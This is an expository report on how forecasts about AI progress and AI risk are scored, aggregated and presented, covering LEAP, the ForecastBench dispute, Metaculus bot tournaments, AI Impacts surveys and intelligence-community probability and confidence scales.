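Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which would beat the median forecast on two of the three dates. But one proof decides all three outcomes, so they should count as a single observation. Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities had pointed to Clay's rule that two years must pass before it can award a prize, so part of the error may come from how they read the criteria.

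The written reasons are worth checking along with the numbers. Some low forecasters thought that AI could only apply known techniques, and the proof is evidence against that view. Many high forecasters relied on a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. These forecasters were right about the pace, but OpenAI announced a solution instead.

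Not every LEAP forecast looks too low. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2027. One panelist noted that no such drug seemed to have started a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had given rentosertib, a drug it found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years. The 1.6% forecast may prove too high unless other drugs qualify under LEAP's definition.

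Scoring long-range forecasts early is biased toward finding underestimates. A forecast that AI will reach 75% by 2030 can be proved wrong before then only by being too low. If progress had stalled, nobody could have shown that 75% was too high until the deadline. The errors in a 2026 scorecard of LEAP's forecasts for 2030 will therefore be mostly underestimates, even if the panel erred equally often in both directions. The XPT's Olympiad question has the same problem, because it asked for the year of AI's first gold medal and could resolve early only if AI won one. Scorecards should therefore give the number of questions still open next to the early misses.

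### The ForecastBench dispute

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests AI forecasters on questions whose answers are not yet known. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from series such as stock prices and interest rates, and half are "market" questions about real events, which come from four forecasting platforms.

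In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, then published its own results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best of these, from a company called Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

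Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are about things a track record should disclose.

The human baseline dates from July 21, 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, and the AI systems have kept improving since. FRI concedes that the statistical extrapolation it uses to cover the two years since then becomes less reliable over time. Superforecasters also have better AI tools now, so a new panel might do better.

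Good Judgment notes that the superforecasters mostly worked without teammates and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomized experiments have found that teams do better. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compares one AI system with the median of a crowd, which usually beats its own members. Both points are fair, since matching the median of 39 superforecasters working alone is harder than matching a typical superforecaster and easier than matching a team of them.

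**The questions may be too easy.** FRI regards market questions as the better test of judgment because they often concern novel events. Good Judgment replies that one of FRI's examples, whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, needs only a climate database. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on market questions, found that the market price was already within five points of 0% or 100% on half of those questions. Market questions make up half of each round, so the market has nearly settled about a quarter of all questions.

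**Forecasters can see the market price.** Each market question comes with the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment cites FRI's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, FRI's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

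By August, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard had scored no better than a copier. Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. He says these forecasters lost to the price they had seen, but his test uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one they saw and harder to beat.

The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". So the objection applies to both sides and doesn't explain Cassi's lead. Of the 527 forecasters, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median had the two strongest results against the due-date price. In 527 tests, some forecasters will beat any baseline by luck, and neither result remains significant after correcting for this. But other people had named both before Dominus ran the tests, so luck in the selection is less of a worry.

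Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions as evidence that superforecasters can beat the market. It reports that superforecasters did so in the test, while an AI system matched the market. The test starts in November 2024, and the Federal Reserve makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers fewer than 15 decisions. By the arithmetic above, that is far too few to tell good forecasters apart.

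### Why the human score fell

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, shows the superforecasters leading the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' published score had fallen to 75.6, though none of them had changed a forecast.

The index explains the fall. For market questions it works like this:

index = 100 × (1 − √(C + s))

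Here s is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, so a negative s means the forecaster beat the market. C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. On their 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so s stays fixed at −0.0173. C rises when new questions turn out harder to predict, and it rose by 37% between April and August.

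| | April 2026 (C ≈ 0.0562) | August 2026 (C ≈ 0.0769) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (s = −0.0173) | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system (s = −0.0220) | 81.5, if it had been on the board | 76.6 |
| Due-date market price (s = 0) | 76.3 | 72.3 |

Scores are comparable only if they come from the same day, when the same C applies to everyone. Comparing April's 80.3 for the superforecasters with August's 76.6 for Cassi would suggest that people were still well ahead, although Cassi's s was slightly better. Plotting the superforecasters' scores over time would make them appear to be getting worse. Dominus recommends publishing s and the score for copying the price, either of which would have prevented the confusion.

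FRI's test found no significant difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), but that supports a claim of parity only if the sample was large enough to detect a meaningful difference. On market questions, Cassi's edge over the market is 0.0220 and the superforecasters' is 0.0173, so Cassi leads by 0.0047. Judging from the confidence intervals that Dominus reports, the standard error of that lead is about 0.012, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor to 0.029 in Cassi's. A gap at either end of that range would be larger than the superforecasters' whole edge over the market.

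FRI said as much in its caveats, where it called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. The headline traveled further than the caveats did. With its record attached, the claim about market questions would read something like this:

> On market questions, Cassi AI's system has a slightly better record than the median of 39 superforecasters, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, working mostly alone, and 57 of their questions have resolved. Both the system and the superforecasters had seen a market price. The scores are from August 2026 and are measured against the market price on the due date.

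FRI promised a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. Good Judgment expects another one-off round would only "reset the clock" and would prefer a continuous contest in which people can discuss and update their forecasts. A single round would still be a big improvement on a baseline from 2024, provided FRI gives the round's date beside every later comparison.

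### Metaculus's bots and professionals

Metaculus avoids several of these problems. In each tournament, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, over the same months. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picks a team of the ten best bots based on other questions, so a bot can't join the team by getting lucky on the shared ones.

These are the bot team's average scores per question against the professionals, where 0 is a tie:

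| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Good Judgment's reply in July 2026 cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals led "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. That description fits the first four rows well but the last two poorly. An AI forecaster's track record can go out of date within a year.

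The spring result came from 99 questions, and Metaculus puts the 95% confidence interval at −4.87 to 2.37. With that much variation, it would take about 830 questions, or more than eight tournaments of the same size, for a gap of 1.25 to become statistically significant. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions but finished almost level with them, because the bots won by larger margins when they won. Reporting only the share of questions won would have made the contest look one-sided.

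Individual professionals still have an edge over the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and Wilson reports that four of the ten did in the summer.

ForecastBench and Metaculus use different questions and different human baselines, and both now show the best AI systems performing close to the best human forecasters. Their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He has a conflict of interest because he works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters.

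None of these records extends very far ahead. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved between January and May. A publisher who uses AI models to forecast AI progress over the next few months can reasonably cite these records, along with the number of questions and the date. For a dashboard of catastrophe probabilities, the same scores show only that the models are good at forecasting things like Tesla's quarterly deliveries, so the publisher should put the horizon of the record next to the horizon of the forecast.

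## Reporting the spread, the averaging method and the answer format

Suppose five people estimate the chance of some AI disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The panel's forecast depends on the aggregation method, the rule that combines many forecasts into one. The mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%.

Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111. Multiplying the five odds gives about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, and the fifth root of that is 0.0358. This converts back to a probability of 0.0358/1.0358 ≈ 3.5%.

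An organizer who picks the rule after seeing the answers can therefore choose between headlines that differ almost fourfold. The rules also respond to different people, as changing one answer at a time makes clear:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| The 0.1% becomes one in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |

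The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the five answers is right but can't tell which, because giving each a one in five chance of being right yields 13.2%. But one careless or attention-seeking panelist can move the mean a long way. The median avoids this because it ignores how far the highest and lowest answers are from the rest.

The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to very small answers. Lowering an answer from 1% to 0.1% pulls the result down as much as raising one from 50% to 91% pulls it up. That is reasonable if the low forecasters can tell one in a hundred from one in a thousand. With AI catastrophes they probably can't, so the method seems a poor choice there. A single answer of 0% also makes the result zero, whatever the others think. Organizers then have to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and the result depends on which number they pick.

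For questions that resolve within a year or two, a publisher can score each averaging rule on past questions and use the one that scored best. No such scores exist for forecasts about 2100, so it makes sense to publish the median with the mean beside it.

When a question has several possible outcomes, the median forecasts for those outcomes may not add up to 100%. If three panelists divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 20/10/70, the median for each scenario is 20%, and the medians add up to 60%. The means are 33.3% each and add up to 100%. Murphy and colleagues therefore report means for LEAP's scenario questions, although they use medians nearly everywhere else.

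### Mean and median in a survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. The *FAQ* by its leader, Grace (2025), lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, so the figures below are from the 2023 round and are more useful as an example than as a guide to current opinion.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers for that outcome were:

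| | 2022 (559 people) | 2023 (2,704 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

A journalist could report the 2023 result as 5%, the median, or 9%, the mean. The choice matters even more for the trend, because researchers' median estimate of the danger was the same as the year before, while the mean had fallen by more than a third.

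The median stayed at 5% because people tend to give round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So about a fifth gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them presumably answered exactly 5%. The median will stay at 5% until about half the respondents answer 10% or more, and then it will jump to 10%.

That jump happened on another question, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions. When the question was about future AI advances causing this, the median was 5% and 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. When it was about people's inability to control advanced AI causing it, the median was 10% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance.

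Extinction through loss of control of AI is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The four-point gap in shares is also small and could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 2.4 points with 1,321 and 661 respondents. Someone who saw only the medians would think the risk had doubled.

The cluster of answers at 5% makes the median robust to missing data. Grace considers the worst case, in which the least concerned 5% of respondents left before the end and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is also 5%.

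### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within them

A panel's forecasts vary because the panelists disagree with one another and because each of them is unsure. Individual uncertainty was clear in the AI Impacts survey, where 48% of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists would miss this uncertainty.

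One probability expresses all of a forecaster's uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, but for a quantity the forecaster has to give a range. LEAP asks panelists for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of what they expect, which are the values they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

Most of LEAP's charts show only the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' median forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues warn that these are "not confidence intervals". If every expert's median for 2030 were 18% of work hours, the band on the chart would shrink to a line, even if each expert thought anything from 5% to 60% was possible.

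The 25th percentile of the experts' medians is easy to confuse with the median of the experts' 25th percentiles. The first is the best guess of someone low in the ranking, while the second shows how low the typical expert thinks the outcome could be. For AI-assisted work hours in 2030, the second figure was 9%, so the median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

The two kinds of spread add up if one measures them as variances:

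total variance = average of the panelists' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

Suppose half a panel expects 10% of work hours, the other half expects 26%, and each panelist's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 8 points. Every central forecast is 8 points from the panel's average of 18%, so disagreement contributes 8² = 64 to the variance, and individual uncertainty contributes another 64. The total variance is 128, which gives a standard deviation of 11.3 points, compared with 8 points on a chart that shows only best guesses.

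LEAP's actual split is almost the same. Across all questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, disagreement between panelists accounted for 51% of the variation and each panelist's own uncertainty for 49%. If these are shares of variance, the spread in a chart of medians is only √0.51 ≈ 71% as wide as it should be.

A pooled distribution combines both kinds of spread in one curve. Grace and colleagues built theirs for the date of each AI milestone as follows:

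1. Each researcher gave three pairs of a probability and a date, such as a 50% chance within 20 years.
2. The team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each researcher's three pairs. The curve gives a probability for every year.
3. They averaged all the curves, year by year.

Pooling takes the mean of the researchers' curves at every point, so if three curves give 5%, 20% and 65% for some year, the pooled figure is 30%. A publisher who reports pooled distributions for quantities and medians for yes-or-no questions is therefore using two different rules. The publisher should also name the type of curve, because different types can fit a forecaster's three points equally well but give different probabilities for extreme outcomes.

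AI Impacts' headline date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people is 2047, the year in which the average curve passes 50%. It is usually quoted as a median, but it isn't the middle researcher's answer.

Pooling hides disagreement, which is the opposite fault to that of a chart of medians. The same average curve passed 10% in 2027, which could mean that every researcher saw a 10% chance, or that a tenth of them were certain and the rest ruled it out. In the second case, a government would do well to ask those who were certain what they knew.

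LEAP's claim that 23% of experts expect AI to reach at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030 has a related problem, because it counts only the experts whose *median* forecast is that high. An expert with a median of 85% and a 75th percentile of 92% isn't counted, despite seeing at least a one in four chance of reaching 90%. The 23% is therefore not the panel's probability that AI will reach 90%.

A confidence interval shows how far the published figure might have moved if the organizers had drawn another sample, which neither kind of spread shows. Grace and colleagues quote such intervals for the XPT's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. They run from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median of 3%, and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The experts' interval is wide because the sample had only 29 experts, and it slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval.

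Neither interval shows the range of opinion. With 29 people, a 95% interval for the median normally covers only the middle 11 to 13 answers, so more than half the panel's answers fall outside it. An interval can also narrow while opinion stays just as divided. AI Impacts' interval for the date of human-level machines was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attributed to the larger sample.

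### Percentages or "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside the XPT. According to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, the respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Those who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others gave it as "1 in X", and their median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

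Grace notes that the second group also read examples of unlikely events first, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The experiment therefore changed the answer format and added examples at the same time. The lightning figure may have suggested what a small risk looks like, and the median answer was 50 times lower. To separate the effects, the institute would need four groups, testing each format with and without the examples.

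The averaging rule can further widen the difference between formats. The five answers at the start of this section, written as "1 in X", are 1 in 1,000, 100, 20, 10 and 2. The mean of those X values is 226, and 1 in 226 is 0.44%, whereas the mean of the same answers as percentages is 13.2%. The median is 5% either way, which is a good reason to prefer it when formats vary. Averaging answers in different formats can't explain the 750,000-fold gap, because both of the institute's figures are medians.

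An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the answer format probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The institute's later survey on catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity offers some support for this. The median LEAP expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow, so the experts weren't limiting themselves to whole percentages.

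AI Impacts tested several wordings of its extinction question, but every version asked for a percentage, so the tests don't show how a different format would have changed the answers. Grace doubts that it would have mattered much. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which can't be a tiny number rounded up.

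This argument depends on people having a real guess before anyone asks them. The public survey suggests that many don't, because people much like those who wrote 5% gave a number close to zero when the question changed. Grace's better evidence is that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest. But people who are already worried may think about the subject more, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

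Even if the format effect turns out to be common, that won't show which answer to believe. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* says that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overweight such an event when a survey makes them think about it. In the podcast episode *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". For probabilities below about 1%, a publisher should therefore split the panel randomly in half, ask each half the question in a different format, and print both results. If the results differ by a factor of ten, readers will know not to rely on either figure to within a factor of ten.

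### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts has asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question is about when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about when they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close together. These are the years in which the pooled forecast reached 50%:

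| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The choice of question can reverse the trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 28 years later.

Sarma and colleagues treat the gap as a framing effect. Grace and colleagues are less sure, because the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That last step seems the most likely cause, because it makes people think of the hardest case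 just before they answer. AI Impacts could test this by leaving that step out for a random half of respondents.

The team randomized the answer format for dates. Half the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the number of years for each. The other half were given numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and supplied the probabilities. In 2023, the first group's forecast gave a 50% chance of machines that can do all tasks within 17 years, and the second group's gave the same chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two forecasts.

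*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to ask for forecasts of quantities. Organizers can divide the possible values into bins and ask for the probability of each, or they can ask directly for percentiles, as LEAP does. A publisher should say which method it used.

Comparisons over time are safer than the dates themselves if the format stays the same. The shift in the AI Impacts forecast from 2060 to 2047 was significant among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. Even the 2023 group with the later forecast expected human-level machines in 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. A reader can trust that researchers' expectations moved earlier between the two surveys without trusting any particular year.

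Some people think researchers shouldn't have to put a number on extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how AI Impacts framed the question. A team at University College London instead asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted more than 4,000 answers by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers were very different from what the extinction headlines suggested.

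The two results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, and 86% of AI Impacts' respondents thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. The open question measures what people think of first, which is useful for learning about their priorities but not how likely they think extinction is.

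### What to publish

The entry on the disclosure sheet should contain the following:

1. The percentiles of the answers, from the 5th to the 95th. For a quantity, the publisher should give them separately for the low, middle and high values that panelists supplied, so that readers can see both kinds of spread.
2. The aggregation rule, with a dated record that the organizers chose it before they saw any answers.
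3. The result under a second rule. For most panels this means the mean next to the median.
4. Weighted and unweighted figures, unless the panel entry already gives them.
5. The answer format, including any examples shown and whether respondents could enter fractions of a percent. If different people answered in different formats, each format's result should appear separately as well as in the blend.
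6. The number of answers excluded, the reasons, and the treatment of answers of 0%.
7. The individual forecasts, without names.

If a publisher drops a fifth of the answers to a numerical question, the median of the rest could be anywhere from the 40th to the 60th percentile of the full set, depending on which answers were dropped. Grace writes that the University College London survey apparently left out 20% of completed questionnaires, though Grace runs a rival survey, so this isn't a neutral account.

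Individual forecasts are the most valuable item, because readers who have them can apply any averaging rule and check the publisher's arithmetic. In December 2024, AI Impacts released open-source code with a reanalysis of its 2023 survey, which lets other people rerun the fitting and averaging. The main difficulty is privacy. In a panel of 29 experts, someone who has publicly estimated a 50% chance of catastrophe may be easy to recognize, and readers could then see that person's answers to every other question. Listing each question's answers in a different random order, without employers or professions, removes most of that risk. It also prevents readers from studying how one person's answers relate to each other, which is an acceptable loss on a small panel.

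For the five imaginary forecasters, the whole entry would take up only a few lines:

> The median forecast was 5% and the mean was 13.2%. We chose the median as our averaging method before the survey opened. The five answers were 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and we did not weight or exclude any of them. Respondents typed a percentage, could use decimals and saw no examples.

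## Intelligence standards for likelihood, confidence, assumptions and revisions

Two panels can publish the same median and the same spread of answers even if one has years of data and the other is guessing. US intelligence agencies address this by reporting both how probable an event is (likelihood) and how well founded that estimate is (confidence).

### From the Iraq estimate to Directive 203

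In October 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that attached confidence levels to its judgments without explaining them. The United States invaded the next year, and searchers found no stockpiles of the weapons. In 2004, Congress passed a reform law that required regular checks on whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, put the requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007.

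The 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the levels. According to a critical paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI (2024) released after a freedom of information request, all the agencies based their confidence mainly on the quality of their sources, but some also counted assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that someone was deceiving them. Senior officials complained that they couldn't follow sentences that mixed likelihood with confidence. In 2013 a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, had analysts state the two separately in the main products, and the 2015 revision of the directive extended this to every agency.

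That revision, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is still the basic text. Later amendments dealt with annual training and the ombuds, an official who hears complaints about biased analysis. The larger changes are coming from Congress. Certain agencies must now survey their analysts about objectivity, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill it sent to the full Senate in May, would write most of Directive 203 into law. It would also require every product of 300 words or more, except those for the President's Daily Brief, to include a section on methods that covers sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes of view. The House committee approved its own bill in July, according to Vance's *House FY2027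 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026), so the two chambers would still have to agree on a text.

Most of the directive's rules transfer to AI forecasts with little change:

| What Directive 203 asks of analysts | What a forecast publisher could do |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources, including their age and possible bias | Name the benchmarks, surveys or models the panel relied on, with dates and funders |
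| Give the likelihood in standard terms, and explain the basis for confidence | Print the probability, then say in another sentence what supports it |
| State the assumptions that carry the argument, and what follows if they are wrong | Publish a second forecast without the main assumption |
| Assess plausible alternatives | Include unwelcome or dull outcomes, such as stalled progress |
| Name indicators that would change the judgment | Give an event, a deadline and the new probability |
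| Explain any change from earlier analysis | Say whether the evidence, the method or the panel changed |

### Seven terms for a probability

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

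Directive 203 prevents this by tying each term to a range. Britain has a similar scale, set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts. Defence Intelligence, part of the UK's Ministry of Defence, developed the original version of the British scale in the early 2000s and has used such terms in its public updates on the war in Ukraine.

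| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
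| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

A 42% forecast is "unlikely" under the US intelligence standard and a "realistic possibility" under the UK one. Adjacent US ranges share endpoints, so the 20% chance LEAP experts gave to AI helping solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The UK ranges have gaps between them, so a forecast of exactly 50% has no matching term.

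A probability scale works only if readers know what its terms mean. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements containing the US terms and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Without a guide, 32% of interpretations matched the official ranges. Printing the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised this to 66%, which still left about a third outside the ranges. Putting the ranges behind a link or in a pop-up did not help much, presumably because few people looked. An AI forecast should therefore put the number in the sentence.

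PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former US analyst, argues that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points, and proposes four broad probability bands instead of seven. It also reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments its author wrote or edited used the official scale.

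The best evidence favors exact probabilities over broad categories. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to the kinds of categories that intelligence agencies recommend. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions were not just noise. The questions were geopolitical and resolved within a few years. The result therefore supports printing exact figures for next year's benchmark scores, but it doesn't show whether anyone can tell a 0.38% chance from a 0.5% chance in a forecast for 2100.

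### What the scale does to AI risk

The US directive's likelihood scale starts at 1%, so, taken literally, it has no permitted term for the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. The Senate bill would require analysts to use the directive's terms, which would write this gap into law. The gap is odd because, under the same directive, analysts should take particular care over alternatives when unlikely events could have very large effects.

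The UK scale covers 0.38%, but it calls both that figure and the AI experts' 3% a "remote chance", which hides the disagreement between the two groups. The 11 skeptics in the adversarial collaboration finished with estimates between 0.0001% and 2%, and the scale would call all of them a "remote chance" even though the highest was 20,000 times the lowest.

For most intelligence questions this hardly matters, since a reader will treat a 0.4% and a 3% chance of a cabinet reshuffle the same way. It matters much more for extinction, because a 3% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 240 million lives, while a 0.38% chance is an expected loss of 30 million. A minister who heard that experts saw "almost no chance" would probably not imagine losses of either size.

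The scale could be extended below 1% by following its existing pattern. The odds at 5% (0.0526) are about five times the odds at 1% (0.0101), and the odds at 20% are 4.75 times the odds at 5%. Dividing the odds at 1% by five, and then by five again, gives bands of roughly 0.2–1% and 0.04–0.2%. The superforecasters' 0.38% falls in the first band, and the skeptics' final median of 0.12% falls in the second.

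The evidence probably doesn't support narrower bands than these. The confidence interval around the superforecasters' median, 0.10% to 0.75%, covers parts of both bands. A publisher should print the figure, the band and the question's answer format together, because the format alone can change such answers substantially.

### What "low confidence" means

In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with having analysts give a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for their confidence in the sources. The agency dropped the system, which seems a pity, because "3%, D" is compact and hard to misread. Under the present rule, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe this decade" breaks the rule, and a hurried reader could mistake "high confidence" for the probability.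 The statement can be split in two: "AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe this decade. We have high confidence in this judgment because..." The Senate bill would not write this rule into law, though the directive would presumably keep it.

The directive still doesn't define high, moderate and low confidence. Other bodies have defined these levels, mostly in terms of sources. CIS's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, from a cybersecurity organization, reserves "high" for good information from several mostly trustworthy sources that hardly conflict. Under PHIA's broader version, British analysts rate their confidence in a judgment high, moderate or low after considering the information behind it, how rigorously they examined that information, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty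 comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. GRADE's ratings of medical evidence serve a similar purpose, but they have no category for volatility, the one AI forecasters need most.

PHIA describes confidence as the "soundness and stability" of the foundations of a judgment. For forecasts of extinction these two come apart. Four months of argument in the XPT barely moved either side, so the estimates are stable, but nobody would call them sound. Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2018 that analysts split confidence into three parts, and their experiments found that each part had its own effect on how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. The split suits AI forecasts well:

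| Part of confidence | FrontierMath score by 2030 (LEAP) | Extinction from AI by 2100 (XPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | Earlier scores on the same test | No comparable event |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Median expert 75%, median member of the public 50% | Medians of 3% and 0.38% |
| Response to new information | Any new model can change the forecast | Little movement after months of debate |

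A single rating would have to average these, so a publisher tells the reader more by writing a sentence on each, which takes little extra space.

The National Intelligence University paper uses an imaginary war between Sylvania and Freedonia to show that some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense. An analyst can judge "probably will invade" with moderate confidence, but not "almost certainly will invade" with low confidence, because poor evidence can't justify near certainty. By the same reasoning, a superforecaster who is 99.62% sure that AI won't cause extinction can't consistently admit to having little evidence.

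But people are often sure on general grounds. Someone who knows nothing about a village can be nearly certain that no meteorite will hit it tomorrow, because meteorites almost never hit villages. Whether little evidence can justify a figure as low as 0.38% depends on what AI is compared with. The case seems similar to the meteorite if AI is compared with the many predicted catastrophes that never came, but not if it is compared with cases in which a more capable group displaced a less capable one. A confidence statement for a tiny probability should therefore name the comparison the forecaster started from, because most of the number comes from it.

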